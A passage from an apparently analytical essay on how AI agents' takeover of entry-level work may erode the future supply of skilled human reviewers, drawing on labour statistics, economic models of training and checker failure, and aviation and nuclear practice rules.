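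The ADP results may also not fully apply to the whole country. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and some entry-level jobs may have moved to small new companies that the sample misses. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024 and could be zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data over a similar period.

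The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in the ADP data. They differ most on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of this. So fewer young people may be starting out in software, consulting and finance even if young people's job prospects across the economy have changed much less.

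### Canada and Denmark

Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring in Canada, as CityNews reported in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). This suggests that something broader is making it harder for young Canadians to find work. AI could still have an additional effect in some occupations, but looking only at exposed jobs could lead researchers to wrongly attribute the whole decline to AI.

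*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links Danish surveys of AI use to government records. According to Lambert and Schindler's summary, AI had little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Surveys of actual use have an advantage over exposure scores, which only estimate what AI could do in an occupation. But the two years ended before agents could handle long tasks, and a small average effect is compatible with a large effect on the few people trying to get their first job. In the ADP sample, 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of employees.

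Humlum and Vestergaard have since found that early-career employment is declining in Denmark too, though firms that adopt AI have mostly reorganised tasks instead of cutting staff. The second finding is more reassuring about jobs than about training, because juniors can keep their jobs and still lose chances to practise, as the surgical trainees did.

### What employers say they are doing

Employers' explanations are weak evidence about the cause. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, notes that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. A company that announces more hiring may want the good publicity.

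IBM said in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the US that year, including for jobs that people expect AI to do. Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of human resources, argued that companies that stop recruiting juniors will later run short of mid-level managers and have to pay more to hire them from competitors. Her argument is close to the supply claim, and it shows that at least one large employer sees a commercial reason to act on it. But the size of the planned increase is unclear without the number of entry-level hires it started from.

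IBM also changed the jobs so that junior developers would spend less time on routine coding and more with customers. They may learn what customers need, which is information that reviewers need and agents often lack. But they will get less practice at working out why a program fails.

The accounting firm PwC planned to cut its entry-level hiring in the US by about a third over three years, Business Insider reported in 2025. A PwC leader expected new accountants to review and supervise AI's work almost as soon as they arrived. Accountants used to move on to reviewing after years of preparing accounts. The new approach depends on whether people can learn to review without that preparation, which is still an open question.

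### Head counts and the ability to review

IBM's plan shows why the number of juniors is a poor measure of how many people are learning to check work. A company that hires half as many juniors as before but has each of them diagnose faults every day might end up with more good reviewers than one that hires as many as before and gives all the debugging to agents.

Job advertisements give slightly more direct evidence of what juniors practise. Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to match advertisements to a standard list of tasks. After 2023, firms that adopted AI became less likely to list tasks that AI can do in their advertisements for junior jobs, with no similar change in those for senior jobs. The firms did not noticeably replace these tasks with ones typical of senior jobs. The researchers' examples of exposed junior work include debugging code and reviewing legal documents,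 which both give practice in finding errors. But the person hired may do different work from what the advertisement describes.

Counting reviewers directly can also mislead, as Gan and Gan show with records from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers there write reports on the submitted papers, and area chairs weigh the reports and help decide which papers to accept. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose from 7,262 to 11,603, while the list of reviewers more than doubled, from 8,950 to 18,325. The resulting fall in submissions per reviewer could be mistaken for evidence that the conference had become better able to cope.

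The list grew so quickly partly because a new rule required authors to help with reviewing. The rule didn't apply to area chairs, whose number rose only from 624 to 823, so submissions per area chair went up from 11.6 to 14.1. NeurIPS, the conference in Leike's example, had a similar increase, from 11.2 to 13.0. More reports don't help much if the area chairs who have to judge between conflicting ones are short of time. These figures don't measure how well anyone reviewed or how long they spent, and the growth in submissions may have nothing to do with AI.

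A software company could make the same mistake by letting every developer approve agents' changes. It would gain many official reviewers without increasing the number of people who can tell whether a change will break another team's system.

The employment gap also concerns future reviewers rather than current ones. If training takes five years, someone who failed to get a job in 2023 would have started approving work in 2028. The number of experienced people in exposed occupations is still growing, so companies that are short of reviewers today probably have more work to review or are using their experienced staff badly. Economic models can estimate when a cut in hiring would reduce the number of reviewers.

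Some of the missing juniors may also be starting later, getting their first programming job at 27 instead of 23, for example. The ADP data can't yet show how often this happens, because most people who were 26 to 30 in June 2026 were old enough to have started work before or soon after ChatGPT appeared. In the sample of firms followed since 2018, the gap for this age group was 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. If the gap grows over the next few years as today's 22- to 25-year-olds get older, that would suggest that many of those who missed their first job never entered the field.

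## Economic models of the future supply of reviewers

A cut in hiring takes years to affect the number of people who can approve agents' work. Economists can use models to calculate the delay and the size of the effect, given assumptions about training, skill loss and pay. So far, they have chosen most of these assumptions for illustration, without measurements of real reviewers.

### A thousand reviewers

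As an example with invented numbers, suppose a profession has 1,000 competent reviewers. Each one reviews for 30 years and then retires, so about 33 leave every year. About 33 newcomers also start training every year, and all of them become competent after eight years.

Suppose employers cut the number of newcomers by 20 percent, or nearly 7 people a year, for five years. The number of reviewers doesn't change for the first eight years, because everyone who finishes training in that time started before the cut. Between year eight and year 13, it falls about 3 percent, from 1,000 to about 967. It stays there until year 38, when the missing people would have begun to retire.

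If the cut is permanent, the number of reviewers also starts to fall in year eight, but it keeps falling for 30 years and ends at 800, down 20 percent.

The delay makes mistakes slow to correct. If employers return hiring to normal in year eight, as soon as reviewers become scarcer, eight small groups will already be in training, so the number of reviewers will keep falling until year 16, by about 53 in total. If employers wait until year 13, when the number of reviewers has fallen by 3 percent, the profession will be about 87 reviewers short by year 21.

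Other changes can outweigh a temporary cut. If everyone retired a year later, the profession would gain 33 reviewers, which would make up for the five-year cut. But if one in ten current reviewers lost their skill through lack of practice, the profession would lose 100 competent people. A permanent 20 percent cut would take until year 23 to cause a loss that large. The amount of work can also change faster than the number of reviewers, for example if agents double the number of changes that need checking.

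Over the next ten years, the number of juniors companies hire will probably matter less than whether today's reviewers stay in practice and how much work they get. The decline in junior hiring since 2022 would matter mostly in the 2030s and later, and only if it lasts.

This example leaves out why employers cut hiring and whether they would notice the cost.

### Cheap work and expensive checking

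Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, try to explain both. They compare what it costs to have an agent do a task with what it costs to have a person check the result. The first cost falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The second falls more slowly, if at all, because it depends on people's time and experience:

$$c_H = \frac{w \times t}{S}$$

Here *w* is the reviewer's wage, *t* is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, and *S* is the reviewer's experience. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, when the code fails to compile, but a bad business strategy may take years to fail. An experienced reviewer can often see the problem without waiting.

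A company uses an agent if it costs less than a person, and pays someone to check the agent's work if the check fits its budget. Suppose *w* is €100, *t* is 2 and *S* is 10, so a check costs €20. A company willing to spend €30 will pay for it. If reviewers' experience, *S*, falls to 5, the check costs €40 and the company skips it. The agent still costs less than a person, so the company keeps using it and relies on unchecked work.

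Experience falls because of what Catalini and colleagues call the "missing junior loop". People gain experience by doing tasks that agents are learning to do, and they lose some of it over time. In the simpler version of the model,

$$\text{change in } S = T_m + T_{sim} - \delta S$$

where *T<sub>m</sub>* is the time people spend on tasks of this kind, *T<sub>sim</sub>* is the time they spend on practice for its own sake, and δ is the share of experience they lose each year. Experience settles where gains and losses are equal, at (*T<sub>m</sub>* + *T<sub>sim</sub>*)/δ. With values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, it settles at 6. If agents take over half of the work, it falls to 3.5, unless people make up the lost time with practice.

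The "codifier's curse" affects people who are already experts. When a lawyer corrects a clause in a contract that an agent drafted, the correction can become training data. The next agent may then get the clause right, which would make the lawyer's knowledge worth less. A lawyer who refuses the work gains little, because another lawyer with the same knowledge can take it.

The curse makes it less attractive to become an expert, but it also reduces the need for experts, because nobody has to catch a mistake that the next agent no longer makes. Catalini and colleagues leave this feedback out of their core model, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

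In the model by Catalini and colleagues, agents become able to do far more than people can afford to check because computing power can grow without limit and human experience cannot. The missing junior loop follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. Catalini and colleagues assume that better agents reduce the time people spend on routine tasks, and they hold practice time fixed when they derive the loss of experience. If experience comes only from routine tasks and practice, it has to fall.

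The most important assumption is that time spent checking agents' work adds nothing to experience. It is easy to miss because the equation has no term for that time. If people learn to check by checking, the loss will be smaller and might not happen at all. Experiments haven't yet settled whether they do.

The core model also holds wages and checking budgets fixed. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let experts' pay rise faster than their experience. For example, someone with four times the experience might check four times as fast but earn eight times as much, so each check would cost twice as much. Taken literally, a loss of experience would then make checking cheaper, the opposite of the core model's result. Cheaper checks may be worse, but the formula includes only their cost, not how many errors they catch.

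Catalini and colleagues use this extension to predict that companies in medicine, finance and defence will hire expensive experts, because failures there are costly to the company. Where the damage falls on others or takes years to appear, they expect companies to check only a sample of the agents' work, or none of it. This prediction seems plausible even if experience isn't declining.

### A better checker and a weaker reserve

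The model by Gan and Gan is narrower and easier to test. Each period, one organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for. The organisation has an automated checker that usually works but sometimes fails. Its staff lose 15 percent of their skill each period unless they renew it.

People and the checker both supply evidence about whether a piece of work is faulty, and each extra bit of evidence helps less than the one before. Gan and Gan measure skill in units of d' squared, on top of the 0.25 that people have without special training. In their formula, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, raising skill from 1 to 2 has very different effects depending on the checker:

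- With no checker, detection rises from 30 to 44 percent.
- With the weakest of their three checkers, it rises from 59 to 68 percent.
- With the strongest, it rises from 99.4 to 99.6 percent.

While a very good checker is working, the organisation gains almost nothing from extra human skill. That skill is valuable if the checker fails, but in the illustration a working checker has only a 3 percent chance of failing in the next period. The organisation weighs the expected benefit against the cost and cuts back on practice and training. The result doesn't depend on careless managers, because the organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from missed errors.

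The table shows where three such organisations end up after their checkers have worked for a long time.

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice (%) | 100 | 31 | 0 |
| Errors caught while the checker works (%) | 86.8 | 91.1 | 99.3 |
| Errors caught when it first fails (%) | 75.0 | 50.0 | 21.5 |
| Errors caught five periods later (%) | 77.1 | 69.7 | 62.6 |
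| Errors caught ten periods later (%) | 77.8 | 74.6 | 71.5 |

With the strongest checker, the organisation does best in normal times but worst when the checker first fails. Its staff then catch 21.5 percent of errors, not much more than the 12.6 percent that people without special training would catch. The disadvantage compared with having a weaker checker shrinks as staff start training again.

These results come from a simulation, and nobody has measured such failure rates in a real organisation. Gan and Gan call their parameters illustrative, and a "period" could be a month or a year, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

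Cutting back on skill can still be the right decision. Averaged over good and bad times, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, and the one with the weakest misses 15.0 percent. But a hospital or a bank may not be able to accept a few weeks with far more missed errors, even if the average is low. It could require its staff to stay skilled enough to catch at least half of the errors without the checker. In the illustration, this rule raises total costs by about 15 percent with the strongest checker and adds nothing with the two weaker ones.

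An organisation that doesn't pay for all the harm it causes will keep too little skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it. When the checker fails, the first organisation catches 23 percent of errors, while the second catches 50 percent. Catalini and colleagues likewise argue that companies will spend more on checking if they are liable for damage or have to insure against it.

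The length of a checker's failures matters as well as its average uptime. Two checkers may each be down 20 percent of the time, one in short, random interruptions and the other in long ones. When interruptions are long, a checker that is down today will probably be down tomorrow too, so the organisation has more reason to rebuild skill after a failure and less reason to maintain it beforehand.

The main result depends on human skill and the checker being substitutes. Some tools make expertise more valuable, such as those whose warnings only an expert can interpret, and improving such a tool could lead an organisation to train more people. Companies can test for this by comparing reviewers' performance with and without the checker. If the checker adds more to skilled reviewers' d' squared than to less skilled reviewers', the result may not apply. The nearest real case is colonoscopy, where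 unaided detection fell after hospitals introduced AI, but this case doesn't show why it fell.

Gan and Gan also calculate how much skill an organisation needs in reserve if new training takes time to help:

$$K \geq \frac{K^*}{q^{L-1}}$$

*K* is the skill the organisation has when the checker fails, *K*\* is the minimum it needs, *q* is the share of skill that survives each period, and *L* is the number of periods before new training has any effect. Suppose the organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 percent per period and has to wait four periods. If it starts at 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 before help arrives. To stay at or above 1, it has to start with

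$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} \approx 1.372$$

or about 37 percent more than the minimum.

This formula is arithmetic and doesn't depend on how the organisation makes decisions. With a training time of eight years and a loss of 10 percent a year, the organisation would need about 2.09 times the minimum. Few companies would pay for that, and few would need to, since an AI reviewer is unlikely to be unavailable for eight years. If it is back sooner, the reserve only has to last until then. The requirement is also smaller if trainees are about to finish, outside experts can step in, or checking by hand keeps people in practice.

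### Why companies may train too few people

In Gan and Gan's illustration, an organisation loses the skill it pays for only when its staff forget it, but in a real labour market, trained people can also leave. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* applies the economist Gary Becker's argument that companies won't pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because competitors can hire the trained staff.

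A firm that trains junior staff risks losing them before it recovers the expense. Routine work used to solve this problem by bringing in income during the training. For example, a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which helps pay for the training before the associate has a chance to leave. If an agent reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income from the associate's review.

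Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a junior costs a company €80,000 a year in pay and senior colleagues' time, and does routine work worth €70,000 a year. After three years, the company has spent €30,000 more than it got back. The training then makes the junior's work worth €40,000 a year more for 25 years, or €1 million. Other companies will pay more for that skill too, so most of the gain goes to the junior in higher pay. If the company keeps €45,000 of it, training is still worthwhile for the company.

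Now an agent takes over most of the routine work, and what remains for the junior is worth only €10,000 a year. Training costs the company €210,000 and still brings in only €45,000, so the company won't hire the junior, even though the training would create far more value than it costs. This is true even if the manager expects a shortage of reviewers in ten years. If the shortage comes, the company can try to hire someone a competitor trained, but its competitors have the same reason not to train juniors.

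Models of apprenticeship by Luis Rayo and his co-authors assume that juniors can't solve the problem by paying for their training, because they don't have the money and can't simply promise to pay later (Kellogg Insight, 2026). Juniors work in exchange for training instead, so the senior wants to prolong it to get more work out of them.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask when this bargain survives AI. They compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. If the trained person's output is worth at least *e* (about 2.718) times the novice's, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. For example, if the novice's work is worth €50,000 a year, the trained person's work has to be worth about €136,000 a year for this guarantee to hold.

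A simplified calculation shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a trainee works without pay and can leave at any time to earn the full value of what they can already do. The senior teaches just fast enough to make staying worthwhile. If people discount future income at a rate *r* and training lasts *T* years, the trainee has to start at a fraction *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup> of an expert's output, and the senior's gain is proportional to

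$$T e^{-rT}$$

This is largest when *T* = 1/*r*. The trainee then starts at 1/*e* of an expert's output, or about 37 percent. With a discount rate of 10 percent, training lasts ten years.

Agents that produce less than 37 percent of an expert's output don't change this arrangement. If they reach 50 percent, a trainee has to start at that level to be of any use, so the senior has to teach more at the start. Training shrinks to about seven years, and the senior gains 6 percent less. At 80 percent, training lasts just over two years and the senior's gain is about half what it was. Once the gain is no longer worth the effort of teaching, seniors stop taking trainees.

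So the effect could be small for a long time and then grow quickly. *Training in the Age of AI* warns that below the threshold, further advances in AI could cause careers to collapse. Some careers below it may survive, since the threshold only marks where the guarantee against collapse ends. Trainees who still find a place may benefit, because they learn more in their first year than they would have before.

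AI can also make experts more productive, which raises the value of training someone. Rayo told Kellogg Insight that whether an apprenticeship is profitable depends on which of the two effects is stronger. The claim that checking agents' work takes expertise therefore partly weakens the claim that too few experts will be trained. If only experts can check this work, and one expert can check the output of many agents, a fully trained person becomes much more valuable than a novice. If checking takes little skill, experts lose that advantage, but most of the need for trained reviewers also disappears.

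*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) examines the effects of a whole economy making the same choice, whereas Garicano and Rayo study a single career. In the model, each person spends 20 years as a novice and 20 as an expert. Novices do routine tasks for experts and learn from them, and a novice's later skill depends on the best expert they worked with or on an idea of their own. Novices meet fewer experts when machines do more of the routine tasks.

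Ide finds that companies automate more entry-level work than is good for society. Some novices would pay to do a task that a machine does more cheaply, because they would learn from it, but they have no money. Novices also can't tell in advance which experts are the best, so the best experts can't offer lower pay in exchange for better training. Either problem is enough to cause too much automation.

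Knowledge keeps growing from one generation to the next if machines are expensive enough, but if they are very cheap, each generation knows less than the one before. Novices then have less to learn, so they are less willing to accept low pay, and employers replace more of them with machines.

Ide estimates that automating 5 percent of entry-level tasks would lower the long-run growth of American output per person by 0.05 percentage points a year, from about 2 percent. Automating 30 percent would lower it by 0.35 points. In that case, slower growth would cancel out a one-time productivity gain of 7 percent from AI within 20 years, and by 2100 output would be about 14 percent lower than without AI.

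Ide calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations, not a forecast. They depend heavily on the assumption that 65 percent of growth comes from people learning what others already know. To get this figure, he takes the midpoint of two estimates of how much growth comes from foreign technology, then doubles it to include domestic learning. The loss from automating 30 percent of tasks ranges from 0.04 to 0.54 points under other plausible values for this share and for how much experts differ in skill.

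He also assumes that all entry-level tasks teach the same amount and that novices learn nothing from one another. If agents mostly take over tasks that teach little, the loss will be much smaller.

In the invented profession of 1,000 reviewers, a temporary cut in hiring stops having an effect once the people who weren't hired would have retired. In Ide's model, losing entry-level work for only 20 years does permanent damage, because the people who miss that work don't become experts who can teach later novices. For reviewers of agents' work, the effect is probably somewhere between the two. Much of what they need to know about today's software will be out of date in 20 years, but an instinct for where systems fail may be harder to recover.

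### What could prevent a shortage

The most obvious objection is that a shortage of reviewers will raise their pay, which will attract newcomers. This contradicts the assumption in Catalini and colleagues' core model that wages stay fixed. Higher pay could quickly increase the supply of reviewers by persuading experienced people to retire later or return to reviewing. Newcomers take longer to add to the supply. In the invented profession, someone attracted by high pay in year eight can't review work until year 16.

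Higher pay for reviewers may also attract applicants without creating training places for them. A company that trains juniors finds it harder to keep them when competitors pay more for trained reviewers. Trainees would have to make up for this by covering more of the cost of their training, for example by borrowing or by accepting low pay for longer. The reply therefore also depends on trainees being able to do this, whereas Garicano and Rayo assume that they can't, as does Ide.

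Employers must also be able to recognise a good reviewer. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, models buyers who can inspect a piece of work to find out whether it reflects years of learning. Inspection is worthwhile only if

$$g \times \Delta q \geq c_v$$

where *g* is how reliably inspection separates the two kinds of work, Δ*q* is the difference in their value, and *c<sub>v</sub>* is the cost of inspecting. If the difference is worth €100 and inspection costs €40, buyers will inspect when *g* is 0.5 but not when it is 0.3. Without inspection, they pay the same price for everything, and people whose work took years of learning can no longer cover their costs.

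Cao is writing about producers of work, but the same thing could happen to reviewers. A careful reviewer and one who approves everything can look alike for months. Few respondents in the LeadDev survey said their organisation tracks defects that reach production. Without such records, companies would struggle to know which reviewers to pay more, so a shortage of good reviewers might not raise their pay much. Cao adds that if fewer juniors gain deep experience, fewer people will eventually be able to evaluate work, which would make inspection even more expensive.

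AI might also shorten training. Ide's model assumes that people learn only in proportion to the routine work they do, and Catalini and colleagues' derivation assumes that practice time stays fixed, so neither allows for this. Shorter training would help a lot. If training in the invented profession took four years instead of eight and people retired at the same age, each would review for 34 years. After a permanent 20 percent cut in hiring, the profession would then settle at about 907 reviewers instead of 800.

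Catalini and colleagues expect AI-generated practice to replace some of the lost experience. They see a limit, though, because an agent can also learn any task that a computer can simulate perfectly. That limit may be less strict than it sounds, since practice can teach people a lot without copying the job perfectly.

How AI helps also matters. In Ide's model, tools that help novices avoid mistakes make them easier to supervise, so experts hire more of them and pass on more knowledge. Tools that give experts the knowledge they failed to pick up as novices make up for some of the loss, but also give novices less reason to learn. Experiments on learning with AI have found both gains and losses, and none has shown that AI halves the time needed to become a good reviewer.

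The third reply is that AI reviewers will improve so much that few human ones are needed. Catalini and colleagues build the opposite assumption, that human checking remains the bottleneck, into their definitions. Once a machine can measure whether work is right, they count that check as ordinary automated work, and they count only what is left as human verification. Something may always be left, but the definition doesn't determine how many people will be needed to do it.

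They also assume that an AI reviewer shares many of the blind spots of the agent it checks, and that relying on AI reviewers therefore makes hidden errors accumulate much faster. Tests have found that AI models share errors, but the extent depends on the task and the models. In the benchmark of real bugs, the best agent caught most of the bugs that human reviewers had missed.

One reply to Gan and Gan's model is that people are not the only possible fallback when the checker fails. Gan and Gan accept that the human reserve can be small, or even zero, if a second source of evidence is good enough. At its high effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected just over half of the wrong Django patches and few of the correct ones. A backup of that quality could narrowly meet a requirement to catch half of all errors without people, at least on similar work. But it would have to keep working when the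 main checker fails, and it might not if new kinds of software cause both to fail.

This reply is the hardest to assess because AI reviewers change much faster than people can train. In the benchmark of real bugs, the best agent caught about 50 percent more bugs than one whose model was a few months older. Someone who starts eight years of training in 2026 will finish in 2034, and nobody knows how much checking will still need people by then.

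Training can be worth paying for despite this uncertainty. In the example of the junior whose routine work an agent has taken over, training costs €210,000 and creates €1 million in value if the skill is still needed. Ignoring interest, and assuming the training is worthless otherwise, it pays off for society if the chance that the skill will be needed is above 21 percent. The company would keep only €45,000 of the €1 million, so it wouldn't pay for the training even if the skill were certain to be needed.

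## Ways of training and keeping reviewers

A company that gives its routine work to agents can still try to train reviewers by reserving some work for people, running exercises or paying experienced staff to teach. Nuclear plants and airlines have long had to keep people ready for emergencies that rarely happen in ordinary work. But their rules mostly maintain the skills of people who are already trained, and it is less clear how to turn a beginner into a reviewer without the old entry-level work.

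### Rules that require practice

In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses* rules require reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, roughly 11 percent of a full-time job. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of shift work under a qualified colleague before they can run the reactor again.

Operators get little practice in emergencies on shift because most shifts are uneventful, so they must also rehearse a list of events, using a simulator where necessary. They practise responding to loss of coolant and loss of electrical power every year, and to the failure of an automatic control system every two years. They also take an annual operating test, which shows where they need retraining.

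Senior operators get credit for exercises in which they direct someone else at the controls, but they still have to decide what to do about a problem such as a leak. A company might want to count directing an agent as practice in the same way, although an agent usually works out the solution itself.

The airline rule is narrower. The *Pilot qualification* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires pilots to have made three takeoffs and three landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, in the air or in an approved simulator. Those who haven't must make three of each supervised by a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The rule doesn't cover the mental skills needed to fly by hand between takeoff and landing, which pilots who rely on automation seem to lose faster than their control skills.

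The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights as well as in training. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA hadn't determined whether pilots were doing so. Of the nine randomly selected airlines the auditors visited, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions.

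Pilots' own reports of how often they fly by hand don't establish that they have kept the skill. In a study of 30 experienced pilots cited by the auditors, 80 percent said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but the pilots' average scores on manual manoeuvres were below the FAA's standard. A pilot who conducts evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots turn on the autopilot as soon as they can during a test, to avoid making mistakes. Engineers whose employer asks them to do some reviews without AI will be tempted to use it for the same reason.

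The FAA repeated its advice in 2017 (Werfelman, *Maintaining Manual Skills*, 2017). Europe's guidance is also still voluntary. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), reports that some airlines require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA wants airlines to choose the conditions for manual flying carefully and to use flight data to check whether the practice makes flights less precise.

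In software too, practicing on real work can cause mistakes. A company could reduce this risk by having people review a change without AI first, then again with the AI's findings. The first review would give them practice and the second would catch some of what they missed, but each change would take longer to review.

Gan and Gan suggest that organisations borrow three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for people who fall below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors reviewers need to catch, not on a fixed number of hours. If ten reviewers each needed 56 hours of unaided checking per quarter, the total would be slightly more than one full-time job.

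### Exercises in place of routine work

The medical education finding that Gan and Gan cite comes from McGaghie et al. (2011), who combined studies comparing traditional clinical training with simulation and deliberate practice. Deliberate practice means repeating a particular task, with feedback, until reaching a set standard. On a hospital ward, a trainee's chances to insert a catheter depend on which patients arrive. With a mannequin, the trainee can do it twenty times in an afternoon while a teacher corrects each attempt.

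Code review could work similarly. A junior might come across a missing security check a few times a year at work, but could spend a few days searching twenty old changes for one. A company could build such exercises from its past bugs, which Yang and colleagues already recommend as material for testing AI reviewers. For example, a trainee could review the faulty version of Cloudflare's login library against the published standard and then read the advisory. The trainee would get feedback the same day, whereas in ordinary work it may take months or never come.

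The medical result concerns specific skills that a teacher can define and demonstrate. It is harder to design a drill for noticing what a sales report leaves out. Exercises can also be too predictable. The Inspector General's auditors describe a 2013 NASA study that found that what pilots learn from scripted emergencies in training may not carry over to real flights. A trainee who knows that every file contains one bug practises finding it, but not deciding whether anything is wrong. Including some files without bugs would help, but exercises built from old bugs would still cover only faults that somebody eventually found.

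Companies can also plant errors in live work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls these errors "canaries" and suggests that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Suppose someone reviews 50 changes a week from an agent that is right 98 percent of the time. They will see about one real error a week, so planting one more doubles the number they could catch, and they can learn the same day whether they caught the planted one. After 50 weeks, the company would know the share of planted errors the reviewer catches to within about 14 percentage points.

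Planting errors in an agent's work for reviewers to find requires someone to invent convincing errors and make sure none reaches customers. Reviewers may resent the deception, or learn to recognise the planted errors while still missing the agent's own.

The simplest exercise is to do some of the work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for people who already have the skill. Shen and Tamkin's results are a reason to try it with learners too, though they come from a single short session.

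A junior could still use the agent while learning to review. They could write their own version of a small feature first, then have the agent write one, and explain every important difference to a senior colleague. The junior would have to decide whether each difference was their own mistake, the agent's mistake or a matter of taste, which is much of what a reviewer does. This takes longer than approving the agent's version, so the company would be paying for training that routine work used to provide at little extra cost.

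### Preceptors and reviewing as a first job

In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, Russinovich and Hanselman of Microsoft argue that coding agents speed up senior engineers but slow down juniors, who lack the judgement to steer the agents and check their work. This gives companies a reason to hire seniors and automate the juniors' work, which would eventually leave the profession without experienced engineers. The article proposes a remedy but doesn't establish that it works, since it is an opinion piece, as InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) notes.

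Russinovich and Hanselman propose continuing to hire juniors and training them through "preceptorship", a nursing practice in which an experienced nurse guides a new one on the job. According to LeadDev, they also want AI systems that record reasoning, expose misconceptions and turn daily work into lessons.

In such teaching, as Choudhuri and colleagues describe it, an expert makes their thinking visible, coaches the learner through the task and steps back as the learner improves. To teach review this way, the senior and the junior could each examine the same agent-written change and write down their concerns before comparing them. If only the senior asked who controls the return address, the junior would learn to ask that next time. The senior would also find out what the junior doesn't know, which is harder now that juniors take their basic questions to AI.

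An AI tutor would cost less, but the theory that Choudhuri and colleagues draw on assumes a reliable guide. A junior who learns from the same model that writes the code may also pick up its blind spots.

LeadDev reports that preceptorship may slow development at first, and that companies would need to see mentoring as a way to keep their staff. A senior engineer who spends one day a week with a junior gives up a fifth of their working time, and the company loses more output that day as agents make the senior more productive. Many seniors also have too much to review already. The company still risks losing the junior to a competitor after the training. The senior also has to let the junior make some of the real decisions, because sitting beside an expert isn't enough, as the surgical trainees found when robots left them with less to do.

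PwC expects new hires to start reviewing almost at once. In reply, the Bloomberg Government column *Accounting Firms, Schools Must Craft Next Generation’s Future* asks, "But reviewers of what?" It points out that large accounting firms are automating the reconciliations and routine checks that taught accountants how numbers connect and where things go wrong.

Suppose a company's books show €50,000 in the bank, but the bank statement shows €52,700. An agent explains the €2,700 difference as a cheque the supplier hasn't cashed. A new reviewer might approve this explanation because the arithmetic is right. But the cheque is nine months old, and someone who has done many reconciliations would know that suppliers rarely wait that long for their money. They would ask whether the cheque got lost or the company paid the bill some other way.

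A new reviewer could learn to ask about old cheques by checking a hundred finished reconciliations, some with known errors, instead of preparing a hundred. After each check, they would find out whether they were right. This feedback makes the reviewer-first approach plausible, but live work provides little of it. If the junior approves the nine-month-old cheque and nobody looks again, the junior may conclude that such cheques are normal.

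PwC began testing training sessions on AI tools for new associates in October 2025 and planned to extend them to all new US associates in July 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *PwC Coaches New Tax Associates on AI Tools in US Training Effort* (2025). Practice with these tools won't necessarily teach recruits to recognise a suspicious cheque. The careers site Vault reports that Deloitte has also begun to overhaul its graduate audit training as AI takes over routine testing.

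Starting people as reviewers may not save their managers any time. An article from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, quotes someone who thinks entry-level hires arguably need more oversight than before, because they have further to go before they are useful.

A large accounting firm could randomly assign new hires to two groups to help settle whether people must learn to do work before they can check it. One group would prepare accounts for six months and then review them, while the other would review from the start. After a year, both groups would judge the same mix of sound and faulty accounts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between catching 40 percent and 50 percent of the faulty accounts, the firm would need about 390 judgements of faulty accounts from each group, such as ten from each of 39 people. It would need more in practice, because judgements by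 the same person aren't independent.

### Designing agents for the people who oversee them

Mitchell and colleagues argue that today's agents wear down the abilities that overseers need, so developers should give those abilities the same priority as the agents' own. One problem is approval fatigue, in which people who are asked to approve every small step learn to click "yes" without reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent instead finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together, and that software check whatever doesn't need human judgement.

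Before an important decision, the system could prompt reviewers to state the assumption behind their approval, or require them to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Recording a view first may be one reason the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study rarely gave in to wrong advice. Code reviewers can't judge a change before it exists, but they can list what it must do. For Cloudflare's library, such a list might have included checking the return address at both steps.

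Companies would have to use these interruptions sparingly. A question that added five minutes to each of 40 approvals would take more than three hours a day. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI.

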